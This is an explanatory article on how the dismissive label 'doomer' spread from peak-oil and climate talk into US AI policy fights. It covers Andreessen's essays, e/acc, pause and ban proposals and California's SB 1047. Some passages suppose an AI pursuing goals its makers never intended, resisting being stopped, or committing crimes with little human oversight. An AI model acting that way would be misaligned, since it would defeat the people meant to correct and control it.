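# The "doomer" label in United States AI policy fights

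## The word, the people it covers and the policies at stake

In 2024 California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a piece in From the New World opposing the bill, called it "a microcosm of Doomer influence" and described the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, as "Doomer-backed".

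"Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who warns that AI may cause catastrophe. It began as internet slang for people who expect society to collapse. From 2023, opponents of AI regulation in the United States applied it to people who warn of AI disasters, and then to the legislators who write AI bills and the groups that back them. Few people call themselves doomers, and those who use the word disagree about who is one.

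The catastrophe in question is usually human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the risk of either is called an existential risk. The fear comes from how companies make modern AI. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a system's behavior, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one in. If a company built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and it pursued something its makers never intended, people might be unable to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants development halted. Other people worry more that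 criminals or hostile states might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, which wouldn't require superintelligence.

### What people called doomers believe

"Doomer" can mean someone who thinks the risk of human extinction from AI is high enough to act on, someone who thinks extinction is likely, or someone who wants governments to stop AI development. In arguments about climate change, the word often means a fatalist who thinks disaster is certain and effort is pointless, a view few people in AI hold.

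The mildest of these opinions is common among AI researchers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy, such as a ban, a pause or testing, and gives no estimate of the odds of extinction.

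Some of them have given odds elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, and Bengio's 20 percent for a catastrophic outcome. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. (These are advocates of a halt choosing their evidence, and "catastrophic" is a wider category than "extinction", so the numbers show that the worry is common and not much more.)

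Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, holds the second opinion. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like present conditions, is that everyone on Earth dies. He and his colleague Nate Soares want development stopped. Many people want it stopped for other reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also guard against mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so a person could support one without expecting AI to kill anyone.

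The first opinion doesn't commit a person to a ban. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement and went on building the technology, which is consistent even if one can call it hypocritical. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent may think that testing removes most of the risk, or that a halt in one country would hand the lead to a less careful developer. Scher and colleagues themselves list rival plans: strict licensing, better defenses against misuse, a single international project, and racing ahead while slowing one's opponents, which is close to the opposite of a ban.

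A person can support an AI safety bill without finding killer-AI scenarios plausible. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, made this point about SB 1047 to KQED, saying that hackers using AI to disable critical infrastructure would be bad enough. Calvin was lobbying for the bill and had an incentive to widen its appeal, but his argument is sound.

Critics often tie the word to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some of its donors fund work on AI risk, partly because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On this view, even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations who would otherwise live, outweighs almost any benefit confined to people alive now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*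 that such calculations present guesses as measurements. They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship program placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Yet they write for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that wants AI governed urgently, and they complain that talk of extinction suits the companies because it draws attention away from harms happening now. Hostility to "doomers" is therefore distinct from hostility to regulation, though the two often occur together in American politics.

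### From incident reports to a ban

Most of the fights concern frontier models, the most capable and costly general AI models of their time. Bills usually define these models by computing power or training cost. Proposals differ mainly in what they let developers do.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell a government office about serious safety failures | Train and release any model without asking anyone |
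| Published safety plan | Write down and publish how it handles severe risks | Train and release any model, while keeping to the plan |
| Required testing | Check its largest models for specified dangers and act on the results | Train and release models after the checks |
| Liability | Answer in court for certain severe harms | Train and release models at its own financial risk |
| Licensing | Get official approval before training or release | Build whatever the regulator approves |
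| Pause | Stop the largest training runs for a set time, or until rules exist | Sell existing models, train smaller ones, resume later |
| Ban | Stay below a fixed limit on capability or computing power | Use and build AI under the limit |

Real bills combine these policies. California's SB 53 of 2025 combines incident reporting with published plans. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols for serious misuse of their technology, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). SB 1047 went further by including both safety tests and liability. Fortune (2024) reported that it would have been the first law in the United States to require safety tests from companies building large-scale models, which The Nation (2024) described as systems larger and more expensive than the most powerful then in existence.

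The biggest step comes at licensing, because a developer then needs permission to go ahead, whereas under less strict policies it only has to answer for what it does. Under the strictest policies, it can't get permission at all.

Liability is the hardest policy to classify. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, objected that developers would answer for major crimes that other people committed with their models. If the penalties are large and the duty is vague, a cautious company may decide not to release a model at all, in which case a liability law restricts it more than a lenient license would. From the New World made roughly this complaint about fines that could bankrupt an individual or a small company. An opponent can therefore argue in good faith that a bill which prohibits nothing would work like a prohibition for some developers. But a prediction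 about the bill's effects is not evidence of what its author wanted. SB 1047 also included a public computing cluster to speed AI development by giving researchers and startups cheap computing power, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Its inclusion suggests that Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, did not want to stop AI.

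For comparison, Congress now has a bill that does contain a ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is loose enough that a regulator might try to apply it to models already on sale.

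Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Milder legislation had also stalled. Six days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on an AI safety bill and that no committee would act before the November election.

### What the pause and ban proposals contain

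The first widely signed proposal, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was modest by later standards. Published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause quickly. Developers were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

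Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, though he preferred it to nothing. His article in TIME went much further, calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied within days that he had meant conventional force, that the nuclear risk lay in the other country's retaliation, and that enforcing a treaty is lawful force, which people don't ordinarily call violence. Even with that clarification, the article demands a great deal, and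 opponents can quote it more easily than any other text against anyone they call a doomer.

He and Soares made the argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis is that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and current understanding would lead to human extinction. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, they turn it into rules. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer:

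- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance to a new international agency, which may refuse or halt it.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so small owners could hardly break the main limit by accident. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Violators would normally face sanctions and similar pressure first, with sabotage or military attack on the hardware as a last resort.

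MIRI's own proposal of November 2025 uses the same thresholds for new training runs. Scher and colleagues illustrate how low these are with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using current models, but no company could legally train a successor on that scale. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, and that the political will for it does not exist.

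The Future of Life Institute followed in October 2025 with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories, a group few people would associate with effective altruism.

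The signatories disagree about whether that was a call for a ban. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), institute president Max Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point about the first condition, which resembles a very demanding safety test. But the second condition requires public consent, which no developer can produce by making a better product, and the work would stay illegal until that consent exists. That is a ban in the ordinary sense of the word, though one that could be lifted.

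### Conflation

A safety bill lets development continue but requires testing, reporting or liability for severe harm. A ban advocate wants a law or treaty to stop or pause the development of advanced AI. Conflation means treating a safety bill's author as a ban advocate.

Another post in From the New World comes close to a pure case of conflation. It states that the Center for AI Safety believes AI research is likely to lead to human extinction, and continues: "Consequently, the bill is designed to harm AI research itself". The post infers the purpose of somebody else's bill from a sponsor's belief about risk, though it stops just short of alleging a ban. By contrast, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that SB 1047 rested on little evidence, used arbitrary thresholds, would hurt open-source developers and dealt with matters better left to the federal government. Whether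 or not she was right, she attributed no hidden aim to anyone, so criticism like hers isn't conflation.

Some claims of a connection are true. The Center for AI Safety organized the extinction statement and co-sponsored SB 1047. The 2023 pause letter listed permanent measures, including auditing, liability for harm caused by AI and the tracking of large pools of computing power. Safety bills use some of the same measures. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route from present conditions to their full agreement. A suspicious legislator could read a reporting law as an early stage of such a plan, whatever the law's author intended.

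Three questions remain about the years since 2023. Did opponents claim that the people who wrote safety bills wanted a ban, or did they mostly attack the bills' likely effects? Did audiences believe the claim? Answering that requires polls, votes and the stated reasons of the officials who decided, because hostile quotations don't show what audiences believed. And was the claim partly true, given who paid for the bills, who drafted them and what those people wanted next?

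## From internet slang to venture-capital essays, to the end of 2023

### Peak oil, a cartoon and the climate

The first people known as doomers worried about "peak oil", the point at which world oil production would begin to fall for good. Internet forums filled with talk of it in the 2000s, and some members, who called themselves doomers, expected industrial civilization to collapse as a result. In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a blogger signing as Doctor Doom described reading a website called Life After the Oil Crash, despairing, and becoming a doomer, then leaving the doomers after finding flaws in the argument. He divided his former companions into fatalists, who thought nothing could help, and "powerdowners", who had a plan for winding industry down and seemed to look forward to it.

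Many of his complaints resemble those made in the AI debate of 2023. He compared the movement to a doomsday cult, wrote that its prophets mostly cited one another, and accused the powerdowners of talking up collapse because they secretly wanted the farming society that would follow. People who fear AI were later accused, in the same way, of predicting a disaster in order to shut an industry down.

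By March 2008, the Canadian press had covered Paul Chefurka, a self-described doomer whose website urged people to eat lower on the food chain and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude. Mockery of doomers already used religious language. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quoted the Toronto Star on the "high priests of the doomer set".

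In September 2018, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, made the word "doomer" the name of a cartoon character. They had been drawing variations on a stock cartoon man and giving them names that rhymed with "boomer". The doomer, who wasn't associated with any policy, was a man in his twenties who wore a dark beanie, smoked, and had stopped trying.

The word then reached a wider public through arguments about climate change. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could prevent a climate catastrophe, and commentators on his essay wrote about "doomers". Some people called themselves climate doomers, and many of them admired a paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, who told readers to prepare for a breakdown of civilization that he considered inevitable. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper "pseudo-scientific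 nonsense" and warned that such fatalism leads to the same inaction as denying climate change.

Mann accused climate doomers of discouraging policy, whereas critics of AI doomers accuse them of demanding far too much of it. People who lobby for laws generally think the disaster can be prevented. "Doomer" suggests a depressed young man in a beanie, so it describes them poorly, which is probably part of its appeal to their opponents.

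### The word reaches AI

People worried about AI already talked about "doom" among themselves. "P(doom)", the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe, probably dates from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity would not solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, and should aim to die with more dignity. The post was close to the fatalism of the oil forums, but within a year he asked governments in TIME to stop the largest training runs.

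Nobody seems to have recorded who first called someone an AI doomer. By March 2023 the word was familiar enough for the blogger Scott Alexander to apply it to himself in the title of an Astral Codex Ten post, "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". By early June, Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares about technology, had published a newsletter describing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964, as the original AI doomer. So people worried about AI were using the word ruefully at about the same time as their critics were using it to mock them.

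People who worked on AI risk also used "doomer" in conversation. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant reported that the word was common at Open Philanthropy and at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety groups, often as a convenient name for a real cluster of views, without insult. Another participant was surprised because they had seen it mainly on Twitter, used as an insult.

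They were discussing a post that set out the early case against the word and also appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site. The author worried chiefly that the word turns a belief into an identity, so that "Given the evidence I have, I think this is likely" becomes a fact about what sort of person someone is. A person can revise an estimate when new evidence arrives, but leaving a tribe is harder, and members of rival tribes reason worse about each other's arguments. The author conceded that "rationalist" and "effective altruist" are also group labels, but people chose those for themselves and they describe broad outlooks, whereas "doomer" mostly came from outsiders and concerns a single prediction.

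The label was also vague. The author had thought it meant someone who puts the chance of doom above roughly 80 percent, but asked around at a party and got several other definitions. A commenter wrote that such a label reduces a whole argument to one small word so that people can ignore it.

The best reply came from a commenter who intended to keep using "doomer". Doomers had once called themselves the AI safety community or the AI alignment community, the commenter wrote, until Yudkowsky gave up on those names because people with other concerns had adopted them. He preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on. The commenter argued that somebody will name a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, and preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one.

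That is a fair point, and the alternatives on offer were weak. "AI pessimist" would take in Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers who are scathing about AI companies and at least as scathing about predictions of doom. Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a scale, with "AGI" standing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people:

- below 2 percent chance of doom: "AGI risk fractionalist"
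- about 2 to 20 percent: "AGI-wary"
- about 20 to 80 percent: "AGI-alarmed"
- above 80 percent: "AGI-grim"

This is much clearer than "doomer", and nobody was ever going to shout it at an opponent.

It is hard to say how much harm the word did by itself. The objectors could point to screenshots of people using it as an insult, which showed hostility but not that anyone had stopped listening to an argument because of the word. One skeptic in the thread thought people on Twitter would split into tribes whatever they called each other.

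### Effective accelerationism and "decel"

The opposing camp chose its own name, effective accelerationism (e/acc), as a play on effective altruism. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the movement to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when a few Twitter users joked about having invented a philosophy and one of them published a newsletter defining it. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several of his puzzled peers asked what it was.

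Jezos and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, set out a doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July 2022. They argue from physics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They say that life does this, that intelligent life does it better, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to wherever they are useful. In their view, regulators who try to steer such a system rely on crude models of something too chaotic to predict, and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. They therefore prefer to let markets find the uses of a new technology and to speed up the process. They add that they have no particular loyalty to biological life.

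Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help the universe do what it tends to do anyway. A commenter on the notes made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the nitrogen in the patient's body will be good for the soil.

These founding notes describe e/acc's opponents as "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", together with the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism. They don't use "doomer" or "decel", catchier names that e/acc supporters adopted later.

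The names soon caught on. Studio Dirt's survey of the movement's vocabulary listed "AI doomers", "decels" and "safetycels". Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google X. The investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast page for *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". The podcast Bankless advertised an interview with Verdon by saying he thinks AI doomers are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

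"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". It also sounds like "incel", a resemblance that "safetycel" makes obvious. Unlike "doomer", which describes what a person expects to happen, "decel" describes what a person wants done. Altman, who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, might count as a doomer on a broad definition but hardly as a decel. A union official who wants slower automation to protect jobs would be a decel even with no opinion about extinction. Many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about most other technology, so when Lonsdale links doomers with degrowth, the description fits them poorly.

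Using the words together, however, implies that anyone who expects danger must want a slowdown. Conflating legislators who write testing requirements with people who want a slowdown depends on that inference, because those legislators have usually acknowledged some danger.

Even a dictionary entry for "decel" didn't tie the word to one policy. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel as someone who believes that technology is moving dangerously fast and "that progress should be deliberately slowed down". Its example, from a TechCrunch article of 20 November 2023, says that decels still favor building new AI and "just want to be more careful about it". TechCrunch was describing the people who signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk. That description might fit someone who wrote an AI safety bill, but it wouldn't fit someone who wanted a ban. A later 404 Media headline,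 *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, applied the word to Donald Trump, who wasn't known for fearing superintelligence.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Marc Andreessen helped build one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay, almost 7,000 words long, contained the first prominent use of "doomer" in an argument about AI policy.

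Andreessen begins with the benefits he expects from AI, such as a tireless tutor for every child and faster growth, then attributes people's fear of it to moral panic. New technologies from electric light to the internet have provoked such panics, he writes, and AI is provoking another. He grants that some technologies have had bad results, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. But he says panic inflates reasonable concerns into hysteria, which he thinks people are now exploiting to get laws passed.

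Andreessen borrows an idea from economics to divide supporters of AI regulation into two groups. When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the law because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out startups and open-source rivals, leaving a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He is worried about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks got bigger.

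So far this is an ordinary argument against licensing, and it has some merit, because incumbents can gain from rules that only they can afford to follow. It would be weaker against a law that only required companies to publish a safety plan.

Andreessen then blurs his two categories. A cynic, he writes, would suggest that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He indicates whom he means with links to a Stanford institute's page about a report on AI's progress and risks, a Brookings Institution article on why the US government should regulate AI, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, and an opinion piece in the Washington Post. His next sentence, about people who take salaries or grants "to foster AI panic", links to MIRI's tax filings and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of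 Humanity Institute. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of the essay, followed the Stanford link and found researchers who reported many benefits along with some causes for concern. He called Andreessen's description of them "a plain old lie". Jacobs is right that the page doesn't support the description, though Andreessen may have been exaggerating carelessly rather than lying.

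The section on extinction brings in the ban. Andreessen's direct reply to the fear is that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the believers never say what evidence would prove them wrong. (The complaint about evidence has some force, since many forecasts of doom come without a date or a test. The toaster doesn't settle much. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still beats people who would prefer to win.)

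He then writes that "these actors" want restrictions "ranging from a ban on AI development" up to airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. He links "ban" to a New York Times report on the letter calling for a six-month pause, and the airstrikes to Yudkowsky's article. He thus puts an actual ban proposal, a temporary pause and a threat of force on one scale and attributes them all to a single group.

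From there he questions the believers' motives and offers three explanations. Some of them build AI and exaggerate its dangers to make their work seem important, he suggests, as Robert Oppenheimer was said to have done with the atomic bomb. Others are bootleggers:

> There is a whole profession of "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist", "AI risk researcher".

Members of this profession, he continues, are "paid to be doomers", and readers should treat their statements accordingly.

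Here Andreessen merges ban advocates and salaried researchers into one group. He says that *some* of the people demanding bans and airstrikes are bootleggers, then in the next sentence describes an entire profession without the "some". He gives no evidence that safety experts as a class wanted development stopped. For the ethicists, the claim is nearly the opposite of the truth, because many of them thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms.

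There is some truth in Andreessen's argument, since MIRI pays people who want a ban, including Yudkowsky. But he relies on the fact that the researchers have jobs. He doesn't argue that shared donors tie everyone else in the field to MIRI's goals, a separate claim that other opponents later argued in more detail.

Researchers' salaries are a reason to check their claims about their field rather than dismiss them. The same applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and who ends the essay by promising to back more of them. Money might explain why a safety researcher supports a reporting law, but it's a poor explanation for supporting a ban, since a safety researcher at an AI company would probably be out of work if development stopped. Someone who wanted to live off AI risk forever should favor endless studies, audits and advisory boards, all of which require an AI industry.

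Andreessen's remaining explanation is that AI risk has become a cult. He notes that California has produced many cults, and says this one has drawn in real experts and rich donors, including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As support, he links to a personal account on LessWrong of life in and around MIRI. He then quotes a definition of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming transformation of the world, and adds references to AI in square brackets. One of these is "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which Yudkowsky had said two months earlier he was not proposing.

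Many movements would fit a definition if their opponents could add their own words to it in brackets. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that calling people cultists doesn't settle whether they are right. He also thought Andreessen had treated Yudkowsky, about the most extreme critic of AI available, as typical.

The rest of the essay extends "doomer" to people worried about hate speech and misinformation, who are another "kind of doomer", and to people worried about unemployment, who are "automation-kills-jobs doomers". By the end, the word covers nearly everyone with a complaint about AI, whatever they want done about it.

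Andreessen does agree that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, the danger that Calvin, the lobbyist for SB 1047, would later stress. But the response he considers is again to "ban AI", which he rejects as futile and tyrannical. He prefers enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense, and doesn't discuss requiring developers to test a model before selling it. The essay presents restrictions as a ban sought by believers, a cartel sought by profiteers, or censorship of what AI may say, and a modest safety requirement doesn't clearly fit any of these.

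Andreessen was describing "the drive for AI regulation" as a whole, not attacking whoever wrote a particular bill, so this isn't conflation in the strict sense. But a reader who accepted his description would already have an opinion of anyone who wrote a bill to regulate AI.

The press picked up the word within a day. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) ran in Fortune on 7 June with "doomers" in its headline. Its leading example of a "doomer" myth was that AI might spread hate speech and misinformation, and the article did not mention extinction.

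### The manifesto of October 2023

Andreessen returned to the subject on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), just over 5,000 words of mostly one-sentence paragraphs, many beginning "We believe". The manifesto contains neither "doomer" nor "decel", though people often remember it as the great anti-doomer text. "Deceleration" appears twice, once as an enemy alongside "de-growth" and "depopulation", and once where Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been stopped from existing, are "a form of murder".

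The 404 Media headline *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* turned the manifesto's sentence about slowing AI down into a statement about regulation. The manifesto is hostile to regulation, but not every rule slows AI down. Andreessen's critics could confuse regulating AI with slowing it down as easily as his allies could.

Most of the manifesto praises growth, markets and cheap energy, but a section near the end is called "The Enemy". In it, Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" has spread these ideas under various names for sixty years. He lists twelve of these names, starting with "existential risk". Later entries include "sustainability", "social responsibility", the precautionary principle, "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

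For a legislator who writes a safety bill, this list is arguably worse than the June essay. To use the essay against the legislator, an opponent had to claim that he or she secretly belonged with the people who wanted bans. The list makes that claim unnecessary because it includes risk management, and a bill that requires a company to look for severe dangers and reduce them is openly risk management.

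Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) offered a milder reading. Andreessen had put the names in quotation marks, perhaps to signal that they were decent concepts that institutions had taken too far. His conduct supports that reading, since he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust-and-safety staff, and his firm had a written code of ethics. But as Axios pointed out, the manifesto leaves readers to decide, with little guidance, where reasonable caution becomes obstruction.

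Andreessen's manifesto makes its debt to e/acc explicit. It closes with a list of "patron saints" in which the handles of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord come before Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, because the list is roughly alphabetical and the @ signs sort first. 404 Media's reporter noticed that Andreessen had also put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and thought he was repeating the movement's story of good accelerationists against evil decels. The reporter considered this a straw man because, in his view, most critics like technology in general and want some say over how companies use it. He expected readers to call him a decel for saying so.

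Andreessen's audience extended beyond Twitter. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and would host him as a star guest at a forum on AI on 24 October.

### Two camps in the press

Over the next four months, journalists came to describe the dispute as having two sides. Fortune (2023) had already described both of Andreessen's essays as largely about bashing ideological opponents. On 20 November, TechCrunch explained to its readers what decels were. On 30 December, Business Insider wrote that e/acc had "Silicon Valley split over how artificial intelligence should be regulated", as quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024), published on 5 January, told readers to expect a lot more of the movement and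 summed up its mission as fighting people who slow technology down. The New Atlantis called accelerationism an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom.

Some writers rejected the story as soon as it appeared. In *The real AI fight* (27 November 2023), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow wrote that effective accelerationists and effective altruists were in "vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". He thought their quarrel hid a shared premise and distracted from better questions.

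The finished version appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 27 February 2024, under the headline "AI's doom or boom". The columnists contrasted warnings from people who had built the technology, including Amodei, Hinton and Altman, with the view of Andreessen, who argued "with equal certainty" against what he called the doomers. They also included a doubt similar to Doctorow's from their colleague Scott Rosenberg, who noted that both sides think AI is immensely powerful and that this belief flatters people who work on it.

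"Equal certainty" is an odd description of the warnings. The columnists quoted Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, which leaves at least a 75 percent chance that things go well, and he expected that outcome to be "really, really great". They also made his estimate sound more severe by describing it as the chance of AI destroying humanity, when he had referred to something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among those giving warnings, and her stated concerns were misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and privacy.

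Nobody on the doom side called for a ban in the column, and the OpenAI executive whom the columnists interviewed about the "doomer view" said he just didn't know. Business Insider had described the split as one over regulation, but the column doesn't mention any law or bill.

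## California's testing and liability bill, 2024

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024, about three weeks before Axios divided the AI debate into doom and boom. Until then, people had mostly used "doomer" in arguments about beliefs and temperament. Now they could also argue about a specific bill, and anyone who suspected its backers of wanting to stop AI could check its text.

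### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", which had to be very large:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
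- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of similar severity

Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous capabilities. It had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and similar details removed. Before release, it had to check whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had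 to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

One clause prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer made that judgment itself and, unlike under a licensing system, didn't need anyone's approval. It had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after the model first went into use.

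An attorney general who disagreed with the developer's judgment had to go to court. A judge could order the developer to stop, award damages, and impose a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine could reach $10 million. These fines applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have a good defense, even if a criminal misused its model.

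Critics called the bill's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". In the final text, it covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. This limit mattered for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

### How the bill changed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, describes a stricter bill. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If it could, the developer would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it would have had to put safeguards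 in place before training.

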